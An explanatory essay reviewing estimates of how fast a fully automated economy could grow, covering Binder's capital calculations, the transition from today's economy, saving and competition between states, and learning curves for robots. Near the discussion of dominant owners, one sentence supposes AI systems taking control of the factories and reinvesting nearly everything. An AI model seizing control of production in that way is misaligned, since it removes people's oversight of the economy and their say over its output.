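Oil is a more serious limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. By Binder's estimate, building a second capital stock as large as the present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

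Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth considerably. Assuming plants run day and night and there are no building delays, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if all the energy comes from nuclear power, and to 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Both figures use projected 2030 costs. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37. Four hours of storage would not last through a night, so a reliable solar grid would need more batteries or another source of power.

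The headline rate of 0.59 does not include a slowdown this large. Binder accounts for both poorer ores and the change of energy source by doubling the capital needed for mining, oil and gas, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The headline doubling time of 14 months therefore applies to an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. If the same building delays apply to the solar economy, it would grow at about 0.40 and double in about 21 months, unless solar panels and batteries became much cheaper.

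### Other countries and coarser tables

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using 2018 data for only 45 industries.

| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 |
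| Average of 16 countries | 0.54 | 1.3 |

The average leaves out Britain and Ireland, where the data give implausibly high rates of 0.92 and 1.14. Ireland's rate is high because multinational companies report profits there from production that happens elsewhere, so the country seems to produce a lot with very little capital. The other results are close enough to show that the estimate does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But the list leaves out China, which makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots.

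The United States grows at 0.54 in this calculation and 0.61 in the detailed one. In part two of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American tables with 71 industries give 0.57. Coarser tables seem to lower the rate, probably because they average industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little. The effect is small, so a more detailed table would probably not change the result much.

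A reader of part three reported a similar figure from a much smaller calculation, estimating that a machine shop with human staff could copy its own capital in about a year. But a machine shop buys its metal and electricity from outside, so this is weak evidence of how fast the mines and power stations that supply it could be copied.

### How far to trust the calculation

Binder's figures for capital are averages across existing plants, but growth depends on what the next plant costs. New plants could be cheaper if they used the best current designs, or more expensive if the good sites were gone. Binder also uses the net value of capital, which falls as equipment ages, so the figures may understate the cost of new capacity. For example, a ten-year-old press might count for half its original price but still work at nearly full speed.

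This could make a large difference. If new capacity in the machine-and-steel economy cost 50% more than the data showed, growth would fall from 70% to 43%. Part of the error would cancel out, since the official figures for wear include equipment that firms scrap only because something better has come along. If technology were fixed, firms would keep using that equipment.

The tables are in dollars, but part three points out that prices don't affect the growth rate as long as each industry makes one product. If steel doubles in price in the machine-and-steel economy, a dollar of machines takes 80 cents of steel and a dollar of steel takes only 75 cents of machinery, but growth is still 70%. Real industries make thousands of products, so they don't meet this condition. The capital figures are also coarser than the rest because they cover only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 detailed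 industries gets the ratio of its group.

Imports cause a different problem. Binder treats the United States as if it made everything itself, using the methods of the American firms that now make each type of good. But some American firms design products at home and have them made abroad, so their sales can be large relative to the factories they own. This would make estimated growth too fast, though the distortion is milder than in the Irish data. Germany and Japan make a lot of their own machinery, and both have lower estimated growth rates than the United States.

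The calculation also assumes that each industry keeps using the same inputs in the same proportions, even though factories designed around expensive human workers would be a poor choice once robot labour was cheap. Better methods would raise the rate, so this assumption probably makes the estimate too low.

Together, these problems could lengthen the doubling time to two years or somewhat more, but are unlikely to lengthen it to ten. For doubling to take ten years, capital in nearly every industry that the growing economy depends on would have to produce several times less than the data show.

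Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection in September 2026 when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on an online forum. Grilo thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but were very little help in judging how likely it was. The objection is fair, because Binder assumes full automation from the start and gives no probability that it will happen, and the von Neumann rate is a maximum, not a forecast. The calculation does counter the view that factories take too long to copy even when robots do all the work, but it has no bearing on whether robots will become dexterous enough to do that work or whether governments will let them.

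## Getting from today's economy to a self-expanding one

An economy can double every year only if it already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, with little machinery and hardly any general-purpose robots. The first doubling would therefore be slow even if AI could run every factory starting tomorrow. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years, and then again in another two.

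### A simple model of the first doubling

In his simplest version, investors build an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g. It also receives a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output, Y. Its capital therefore changes each year by

dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts with nothing and Y stays constant, its capital after t years is

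K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the sector produces as much as the existing economy. That takes capital of kY, where k is the capital-output ratio. Setting K equal to kY gives the time of the first doubling:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing. An automated sector couldn't use most of the rest, so 13% is roughly the most it could receive. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, close to the present American ratio, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if the sector receives 13% of GDP and 12.5 years if it receives 0.1%. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years.

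| Share of existing output received | Years to double if g is 0.6 | Years to double if g is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 17.7 |

The share has little effect on the time needed because it is inside the logarithm. At a growth rate of 0.6, a sector that receives a tenth as much needs only about four more years, the time it takes to grow tenfold by itself. For the United States, 0.1% of output is about $30 billion a year, which a few large companies could afford.

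Two of these assumptions are questionable. If the automated sector received the full 13%, nothing would be left to replace the machines and houses that wear out elsewhere. Halving the share adds about a year. But a capital-to-output ratio of 3 is too high for the new sector. To grow 60% a year by reinvesting all its output, it must produce at least 60 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, so it needs at most $1.67 of capital per dollar of annual output. With both corrections, the estimate is 4.7 years, almost the same as before.

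A more serious weakness is that in the model, each dollar invested buys a dollar's worth of whatever the automated sector needs. In practice, investors can't buy a thousand machine tools if industry makes only a hundred.

### Following each industry

Binder therefore also models the transition for 71 American industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of every industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its existing plants allow. Industries have to supply each other's materials and capital, as in the calculation of the long-run rate, but now they also have to supply consumers. Consumption stays at today's level, so people don't have to become poorer on average. Net exports don't change either, so the new factories can't depend on extra imports.

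The planner's final goal makes little difference if it is far enough in the future. A driver crossing a country usually heads for the nearest motorway, even if it is out of the way, and leaves it close to the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should first build machine tools and steelworks, keep the economy in its fastest-growing mix, and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll road. The model can therefore use the fastest-growing mix without specifying what people will eventually want.

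Industries grow at such different speeds that the whole economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and basic metals double within months because the planner prioritizes them and they start very small. Construction takes somewhat longer, and electricity and other utilities take the longest. All production needs energy, so the model uses utilities to measure the economy's size.

| Years until utilities reach | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computing paid for, present hours | Robots and computing paid for, day and night |
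|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's output | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its long-run growth rate.

Utilities are slow to expand partly because power stations need so much capital for each dollar of electricity, and machine makers and builders have to expand before they can supply that capital. Energy is also already a large industry, so the planner can't multiply it by redirecting a small amount of output from other industries, as it can with machine tools.

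Total electricity output may understate how much industry has grown. If homes and shops used half of today's supply and their use stayed the same, doubling the total would triple the supply for industry. A country could also make far more machines or weapons before its power supply doubled.

The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. The early growth roughly matches what Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could achieve after a surge in demand. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, much less than the accompanying power stations and factories. But the model has no separate industry for precision gears, so a gear shortage could delay the first few million robots without showing up in the model.

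### Building delays and old capital

These results assume that new plants start working immediately. The next table adds an average delay between using materials and having a working plant. It assumes that plants run day and night, and shows the years until utilities first double, followed by the additional years until they double again.

| Most of output that can be reinvested | No delay | Half a year | One year |
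|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

Each extra half-year of delay adds about a year and a half to the first doubling, because the delays follow one another. Builders must finish a machine-tool plant before its tools can equip a turbine factory, and the turbine factory before its turbines can go into a power station.

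Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, assuming that robots build around the clock. The first doubling would then take about four to five years. At today's usual building times of one to two years, the average delay would be 0.5 to 1 year, and the first doubling would take roughly four to six years with half of output reinvested. The model gives every industry the same delay, although power stations may take longer to build than other plants.

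The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of. In the model, converting or scrapping this surplus saves a few months at most, even if the planner can reuse an unrealistically large share of what it scraps. People still need most of the existing capital, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making steel or electricity. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars also makes a negligible difference. Converting car plants could still bring the first robots sooner, but it would do little to expand the power supply.

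### Prices and jobs in the early years

Binder expects prices to rise early. The rise would come from investors outbidding other buyers for machinery and construction workers, long before the new factories added much to supply.

The data centre boom has already had this effect on gas turbines. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* reports a projection by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that turbine prices will nearly triple between 2019 and 2027, to $600 per kilowatt. Worldwide orders had reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025, while makers could produce 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch* reports that the cost of a complete combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, has tripled since 2021 to almost $2,800 per kilowatt. By these figures,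 turbines account for only about a fifth of the increase. Most of it probably comes from construction and other equipment, which an industrial explosion would need in much larger amounts.

Such shortages can occur without an industrial explosion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 possible signs of an economic transformation and found no decisive evidence of one in July 2026.

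Higher prices would also draw more people into factories, as in Forethought's first stage, but only for a few years. Once the number of robots was doubling every year or so, robots could replace new workers soon after they were trained.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* fears that many people would be worse off during the boom. Energy and materials would become more expensive, and interest rates might soar as investors borrowed to build. Anyone who had moved to a lower-paid job could then struggle to repay or refinance old debts. Although the model keeps total consumption at today's level, people who lost their jobs could still consume much less while factory owners consumed more.

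### Whether markets would act like the planner

The planner knows which industries will have to grow and starts building in time, whereas companies have to guess. A turbine maker that builds a new plant loses money if the expected factories are never built, and factory owners hesitate to build without a power supply. Economists have long used "big push" theories to study investments like these, which are profitable only if many other companies invest too.

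*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes another way an economy could get stuck. In its model, machines take over workers' tasks and income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes a large stock of machines affordable. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital.

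The economy will not move from the first state to the second, high-capital state if investors judge returns correctly. The move requires investors to overestimate returns for a time, so that high share prices encourage companies to build. Interest rates rise during this boom. If investors lose confidence after companies have built enough, share prices fall but the economy continues to the high-capital state. If they lose confidence too early, the economy returns to the first state.

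This trap is less likely with full automation. In Caballero's model, returns fall once AI capital reaches a limit set by shortages of data, power and infrastructure and by how much organisations can absorb. If automated factories could grow by 60% a year, they would earn far more than any normal interest rate, so investors wouldn't have to overestimate their returns. But someone would still have to pay for the first factories before anyone had seen such returns, and a few expensive failures could deter later investors.

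Gas turbines also show how slowly suppliers can respond. American orders averaged below 10 gigawatts a year over two decades, then jumped to 51 gigawatts in 2025, according to S&P Global. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy is now filling orders for 2030 and 2031. Turbine makers have reason to be careful because they had too much capacity for much of the past decade (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). GE Vernova has 116 gigawatts under contract, almost six years of production at its current 20 gigawatts a year. It plans to reach 30 gigawatts in 2030, but an analyst told Utility Dive that this depends on firm future orders.

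A 50% increase by 2030 is far too slow for a power supply that is meant to double in four years and then again in two. Robots could ease the shortage of specialised workers that now limits turbine makers, and solar panels could provide some of the power instead. Turbine makers would still fear being left with empty factories.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* leaves order queues out of its building delays because they don't reflect how long a turbine takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy with the right mix of industries, but during the transition the shortage of turbine factories is a large part of the problem. The 71-industry model includes capacity limits but groups turbines with other machinery, so in the model a maker of farm equipment can in effect fill a gap in turbine production.

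Governments could reduce suppliers' risk by ordering early. In RUSI's podcast episode *Creating Destruction*, the historian Mark Wilson explains that French and British orders expanded American arms production long before Pearl Harbor, so the United States already had more capacity when it entered the war. Wilson also argues that business leaders relied on their workers, the government and the military for the wartime expansion, rather than achieving it by themselves. The wartime surges are therefore better evidence of what an economy can do with a large, committed buyer than of what markets would do alone.

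Permits would add further delay. A planner could apply for them years ahead, but a company that discovered a power shortage only when it needed the power would have to wait. S&P Global reports that some American developers already avoid the long wait for a grid connection by building power plants at their data centres. These developers still have to wait for turbines.

Binder argues that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion, and that a few years' delay matters little when AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. But such a delay could matter a great deal between rival countries. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would produce four times as much as its rival.

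## Who would reinvest the output and who would want it

Factories that could double every year would do so only if their owners put much of the output into building more factories. A common objection is that owners wouldn't, because production exists to serve buyers. The objection combines three claims: people who lose their wages can't buy anything, people's wants are limited anyway (no one needs a new car every week), and owners would therefore have no reason to keep investing.

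### Customers without wages

*Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013), a blog post about automation and jobs, says that "Robots do not drive final consumption — people do." A toy robot may use up batteries, but its owner needs an income to buy them. Most income now comes from work, and the economist Anton Korinek says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI could shrink workers' share considerably.

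Whatever buyers pay for output becomes somebody's income. If an economy sells $100 of goods and wages fall from $67 to $10, the owners of machines receive $90 instead of $33. Total spending falls only if they leave the extra money idle. They can spend it on themselves or buy machines from one another. For example, a mine owner orders excavators, the excavator maker orders steel, and the steelmaker orders ore. Binder's calculation of the fastest possible growth describes such an economy, in which consumers get nothing and every industry still sells all it makes.

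Growth does not need wage earners as customers. Spending could still collapse for a while if workers lost their jobs before owners decided what to build. People who owned no machines would depend on tax-funded payments, gifts or shares in the companies that owned them.

### Whether machine income can pay for more machines

Lost wages also matter because workers' savings fund part of today's investment. Edhan and Hellman work out when automation could continue without those savings, a condition they call breakaway. Their model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's work but can be built and owned by investors like capital. Breakaway occurs when the money saved from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain the machines and automate further tasks.

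Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 40 go to the owners of machines and 60 to workers. Owners save half their income and workers save a tenth, so total saving is 20 + 6 = 26. If continued automation costs 24 a year, owners' saving covers 20 and the other 4 must come from workers' saving. Once owners' income reaches 48, they save 24 and can fund automation alone, provided that its cost has not risen.

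Falling wages would not necessarily reduce this funding. In the example above, each dollar that moves from workers to owners raises saving by 40 cents. Funding would run short only if owners saved a smaller share than workers, if output fell, or if the cost of automation rose faster than saving. That cost could well rise. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs ten times as much once machines do 90% of them as it does at the start.

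Breakaway could also happen while output falls. If machines take over tasks that people still do better, output falls, but more of the remaining income goes to the owners who fund automation, so the economy could still pay for its own automation. An economy could also reach breakaway while people still did many tasks, or automate nearly everything and still need workers' savings.

Owners of capital now receive about a third of income, and rich economies invest roughly a fifth of output, so owners could fund all of that investment by saving 60% of their income. An industrial explosion would need much more investment. If half of all output were reinvested and owners saved 80% of their income, they would have to receive about 63% of total income to fund it. Automation would shift income towards owners, so funding looks like a problem mainly in the early years.

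Wages would not necessarily disappear at once either. In the model, more artificial labour reduces total wages only if it replaces people easily. If physical capital earns a third of income, more robots raise total wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3. Jobs can also remain after most of their tasks are automated. If machines do 90% of all tasks and a job consists of ten tasks drawn at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one still needs a person.

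### How much people could want

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The estimate excludes things that would become affordable only if production were cheap, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

But a tenfold rise in output is only 3.3 doublings. An economy that doubled every 14 months would get there in about four years, plus extra time for the slow first doubling. If people wanted a hundred times today's output, growth could continue for 6.6 doublings, or for ten if they wanted a thousand times. Limited wants might therefore end an industrial explosion within a decade or so, but they would not stop it from starting.

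Poor people's needs also create no orders for factories unless someone pays. The people with the most unmet wants would often have no wages or property, so taxes or gifts would have to fund their purchases. Otherwise, factories would make what owners wanted.

Rich people already show some signs of having enough manufactured goods. A billionaire may own several houses but has little use for a thousand refrigerators. Much of a very large fortune goes into investments, and some of the rest goes into services and handmade goods, which appeal partly because of the labour they take. As machine-made goods became cheaper, they would take up a shrinking share of spending, as in cost disease. This doesn't directly limit the number of factories, because people who run out of things to buy may save more, but it does give them less reason to save for later consumption.

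Some wants have no obvious limit. People might always pay for research into longer and healthier lives, and that research could use any number of laboratories and robots. States could keep wanting more weapons, since what each needs depends on what its rivals have. Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technologies that an industrial explosion would make possible. Rulers might also want enormous monuments or try to remake the world to fit an ideology.

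However, weapons and monuments use up output without producing more of it, so they count as consumption. A government that wanted the largest possible army in ten years would build factories first and weapons later, but one that feared an attack next year would have to build weapons at once and grow more slowly.

### Taking the gains as leisure

People could also use higher productivity to work less, as they have in rich countries over the past century. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35. They might then retire early or work 15 hours a week. If enough people did this, output might hardly rise even though each hour of work produced far more.

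This is a good objection to explosive growth in an economy that still needs workers. If people worked fewer hours, that would limit the gains from AI-directed human labour and make labour scarcer for any tasks that still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20 and everyone worked half as many hours, the limit on output would fall from 20-fold to tenfold.

In a fully automated factory, production doesn't depend on how many hours people work. Growth then depends on whether owners think they have enough capital. A family can use only so many robot servants, and it might prefer to spend the income from its machines on consumption rather than on more machines.

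### How much people would choose to save

Economists describe this choice with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

growth = (g* − r)/n

Here g* is the fastest possible growth rate, which is also the return on reinvested output. The number r measures impatience, the yearly rate at which people value something less because it comes later. The number n measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more unit if n is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if n is 2.

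The rule comes from comparing a unit consumed now with the same unit reinvested, which grows at the rate g*. People discount later consumption at the rate r because they are impatient, and by a further n times the growth rate because they will be richer then and an extra unit will matter less. They save until the gain from reinvesting equals the two discounts combined, so g* = r + n × growth, which rearranges to the formula above.

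*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule to reduce its main estimate of the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, so that the economy doubles in about 26 months instead of 14. The reduction corresponds to an r of about 0.1 and an n of about 1.5. (With the rounded rate of 0.59, the formula gives 0.33.) People would then reinvest about 55% of what was left after replacing worn-out capital.

This table applies the rule to other values, again with a fastest possible rate of 0.59, and gives the doubling time in years.

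| Impatience (r) | n = 1 | n = 1.5 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Most estimates of n lie between 1 and 2. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. An r of 0.1 is high for ordinary impatience, but it could also reflect people's belief that they have roughly a 10% chance each year of losing everything to war or some other catastrophe, which would give them less reason to save.

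People wouldn't need to become more patient to save this much. With a return of 5%, an r of 0.02 and an n of 1.5, the rule gives growth of 2% a year, close to what rich countries have experienced. People would save far more in an automated economy because the return would be more than ten times as high.

The weak point is the value of n, because the estimates come from people whose consumption changes slowly and may not apply when consumption doubles every two years. If wants are limited, n would rise as people got richer. If n were 5 and r were 0.1, growth would fall to about 10% a year and the economy would take seven years to double.

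In his article for a general audience, Binder assumes that the economy reinvests half its output, and finds that output and consumption both double every 20 months. This implies a fastest possible growth rate of about 0.83 a year, which is close to his figures before he adds building delays and costlier mining. With those included, an economy that reinvested half its output would double in a little over two years.

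Saving more would also benefit consumers fairly soon. People in an economy that reinvests 80% of its output would at first consume only two-fifths as much as people in an economy of the same size that reinvests 50%, if both have a fastest possible growth rate of 0.59. After about five years they would consume more, and the gap would keep widening.

### Why savers would outgrow spenders

The Ramsey rule describes one planner choosing how much a whole economy saves. Binder argues that competition would push saving higher, because firms compete for markets and countries for power. In his example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if they reinvested everything. The first does, while the second reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second (e^(0.4 × 2)), and after ten years about 55 times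 as much. Even if the first had started at a tenth of the second's size, it would have overtaken the second within six years.

No country can reinvest all its output, because its people have to eat. If the first country reinvested 80%, its lead would double about every three years, which is still fast by the standards of international politics.

The average reinvestment rate would rise even if no owner changed their own rate. Suppose industry would grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 per year if all output were reinvested, and that owners of half the world's industry reinvest 80% while owners of the other half reinvest 40%. After ten years, the high savers would own over nine-tenths of all industry, and the average reinvestment rate would have risen from 60% to about 77%.

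It is less clear whether the low savers would mind. Their output would still double every three years, and they would consume far more than anyone does today. They would have reason to worry if the high savers could use their size to threaten them or outbid them for land and ore. So the argument is strongest for rival states and weaker for households, which can be content to get rich more slowly than their neighbours.

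The example also treats each country as closed to foreign investment. A country that saved little could still industrialise quickly if foreigners paid for its factories, but the foreigners would then own them and could take the profits home. The host country's government could tax or seize the factories, so foreign owners might gain less power than one would expect from the growth figures.

### What could hold competitors back

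Rules in one place would do little by themselves. If one American state banned the robots, Binder says, the factories would go up next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to defect would remain.

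This makes a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely, but states could still agree to grow more slowly. Mines, steelworks and power stations are hard to hide, so rivals could probably detect a large breach. They would have to respond quickly, before the country that broke the agreement built a large lead.

Fear of being left behind could also encourage an agreement. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a hypothetical economy shared equally among 100 people. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that no group may outgrow the rest. Forethought doubts that this fear would be decisive, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government could stop its own country from splitting.

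Taxes would slow growth even without a ban. If governments took half the return on capital and spent it on consumption, owners would earn a return of 0.295 a year instead of 0.59. With an r of 0.1 and an n of 1.5, growth would fall from 0.33 to 0.13, and the doubling time would rise from about two years to more than five. The revenue could support people who had lost their wages. Owners would have a strong incentive to build new factories in countries with lower taxes, so high rates would need some international agreement.

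Competition would end if one country or group came to control nearly everything. Forethought thinks this could happen if growth sped up as economies got larger, so that a country or bloc with more than half of world output kept pulling ahead. The United States now has about a quarter of world output, and more than half together with its allies. Its own share could reach about 70% if AI gave it a lead like the one Britain gained in the industrial revolution. But other countries could copy its technology. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, for example to German factories, where most of the machines and workers would not be American. Forethought therefore expects one country to outgrow the rest only if it makes a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

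A dominant owner would have no rival to keep up with, so growth would depend on what that owner wanted. It might stop early or continue long after ordinary consumers would have had enough. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need neither, and could keep consumption low and reinvest nearly everything. AI systems that had taken control of the factories could do the same.

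## How robots and factories would improve, up to nanotechnology

Owners who reinvested their output would buy better machines each time. Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes that industry keeps its 2017 methods. He expects those methods to change within a few doublings, when AI minds would far outnumber human ones and would be redesigning production. Such improvements make growth accelerate. If machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many in a year, so the stock of machines doubles in half the time.

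### How experience lowers costs

Forethought found no reliable long-run data on robot costs, so it looked at how many doublings of production it took to halve costs in other industries.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
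| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

It concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Each doubling in the number of robots would then cut costs by 50% if it took one doubling, or by 13% if it took five. At the middle figure of three, costs would fall about as much per doubling as they have for solar panels.

The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured doublings of cumulative research spending rather than production. Forethought assumes that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. ARK Invest has not published the data behind its figure for robots.

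### From yearly doublings to a physical limit

Suppose the number of machines doubles in one year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

| Machines, compared with the start | Years since the start | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 8 | 3 | 6 months |
| 64 | 4.5 | 3 months |
| 512 | 5.25 | 6.5 weeks |
| 4,096 | 5.6 | 3 weeks |

The periods of 3, 1.5, 0.75 years and so on add up to six years, by which time the number of machines would in theory be infinite. The total is two years if costs halve after every doubling and ten years if they halve after every five. Learning makes most of its difference late, since the economy would grow 64-fold in six years even with fixed technology, compared with 4.5 years with learning in the six-year case.

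A physical limit would stop this growth before the six years were over. Forethought expects that limit to be energy, since robots could be made of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, as human bodies are. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If robots were as efficient as human bodies and used 5% of the sunlight, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them. That would be one robot for every 1.5 square metres of land, with none of that energy left for the factories that made them, so the real limit is probably much lower.

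Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought wrote its note, so reaching 100 trillion would take a billionfold increase. Forethought extends the learning curves over this whole range. The doubling time then falls from a year to a few days if halving the cost takes five doublings, to a few hours if it takes three, and to less than a second if it takes one. The last result is absurd, so the curves can't continue that far.

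The rest of industry has much less room to grow than humanoids do. People already use about 18 trillion watts, so using 5% of the sunlight would be roughly a 550-fold increase, or nine doublings. By the table above, the doubling time would then be about six weeks instead of a few hours, or more than three months if halving costs took five doublings.

### Whether cheaper machines would multiply that much faster

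Forethought warns that its calculation covers only robots. If factories, machines or infrastructure improved more slowly and had no good substitute, they could hold back everything else.

Robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to copy. By Binder's figures, even free robots and computing would raise the growth rate by less than a tenth. To double it, industry would also have to make buildings, power stations and machine tools much more cheaply.

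Suppose half the cost of copying the economy goes to goods whose cost halves with each doubling, and the other half to goods whose cost halves every five doublings. After ten doublings, the first group costs about a thousandth of what it did and the second a quarter. The total cost has fallen to about an eighth, and nearly all of what remains is for the second group. A one-year doubling time would shrink to about six and a half weeks. If everything had improved as fast as the first group, it would shrink to under nine hours.

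Cheaper machines also help less if they take as long to build as before. In a simple model from Binder's technical account, growth follows

g = a × e^(−gT)

where a is the new capital that each unit of capital makes per year, and T is the delay in years before new capital starts working. This table starts from an economy that would double in a year without any delay.

| Cost of machines | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
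|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 16 months |
| Half | 6 months | 9 months |
| A quarter | 3 months | 6 months |
| An eighth | 1.5 months | 4 months |

Growth still accelerates, but industry has to learn to build faster as well as more cheaply to get the full benefit.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall in costs comes from production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts that assume a steady fall in cost each year. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Production may lower costs, but lower costs also attract buyers, which raises production. Research may also lower costs regardless of how much is produced.

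The difference would matter a great deal in an industrial explosion. Suppose an industry has doubled its cumulative production every three years and cut costs by 20% each time, so that costs halve about every nine years. If the added production caused the cuts, doubling cumulative production every year would halve costs in about three years. If research at a fixed pace caused them, halving costs would still take about nine years. But AGI would probably speed up research too, so nine years is too pessimistic.

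Even the recent costs of robots are uncertain. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that costs had fallen by 40% a year, although Goldman had earlier forecast falls of only 15–20%. Costs halve in 1.4 years at the faster rate and in three to four years at the slower rates.

### Whether superintelligence would learn more from each robot

A commenter on Forethought's note expected superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings than people to halve costs, because it could learn more from each unit. Davidson answered that this would probably be a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, the doubling time might fall to a month once the world had 10 billion robots, instead of 100 billion. After that, each doubling would cut costs by the same percentage as before.

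The commenter then imagined ten-year-olds running a robot company. Davidson thought they would eventually get stuck, however many robots they made, and suggested that people might also reach a plateau that superintelligence could get past. The commenter added that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first try, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. Davidson accepted that AI might find similar improvements in how to develop technology, and could then learn perhaps 10,000 times as much as people from the same experience.

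Even a one-time gain could therefore be large. If costs halve with every three doublings of experience, learning ten times as much per robot would cut the doubling time by a factor of about 2.2 for a given number of robots, and learning 10,000 times as much would cut it by a factor of about 20. The factors of ten and 10,000 are guesses. AI would still have to wait for some experiments, such as testing how long a bearing lasts.

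### Faster growth with known methods

Industry could also grow faster by using existing methods. The third part of Binder's technical account estimates that this alone would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The estimate starts from the growth rate of 0.68 a year, which already allows for each industry's building delays.

Binder first removes what companies need only because they employ people. He cuts offices, staff lunches and payroll systems entirely, and takes 10% off the cost of factory buildings and vehicles, which would no longer need washrooms or driver's cabs. This raises growth to 0.88. He is more confident about this change than about the others, and it seems a safe assumption for a fully automated economy.

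The next change is to make equipment cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase when interest rates are around 5%. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the machine's life, so the machine would do nearly all of its work when that work was a negligible share of total output. It would be better to build a lighter machine sooner and replace it when it wore out. This has limits, because a foundation must still carry its load and a power line its current. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could be, and he says that no measurements support the figures. By these estimates, making this change without the others would add a little less than 0.17 to the growth rate.

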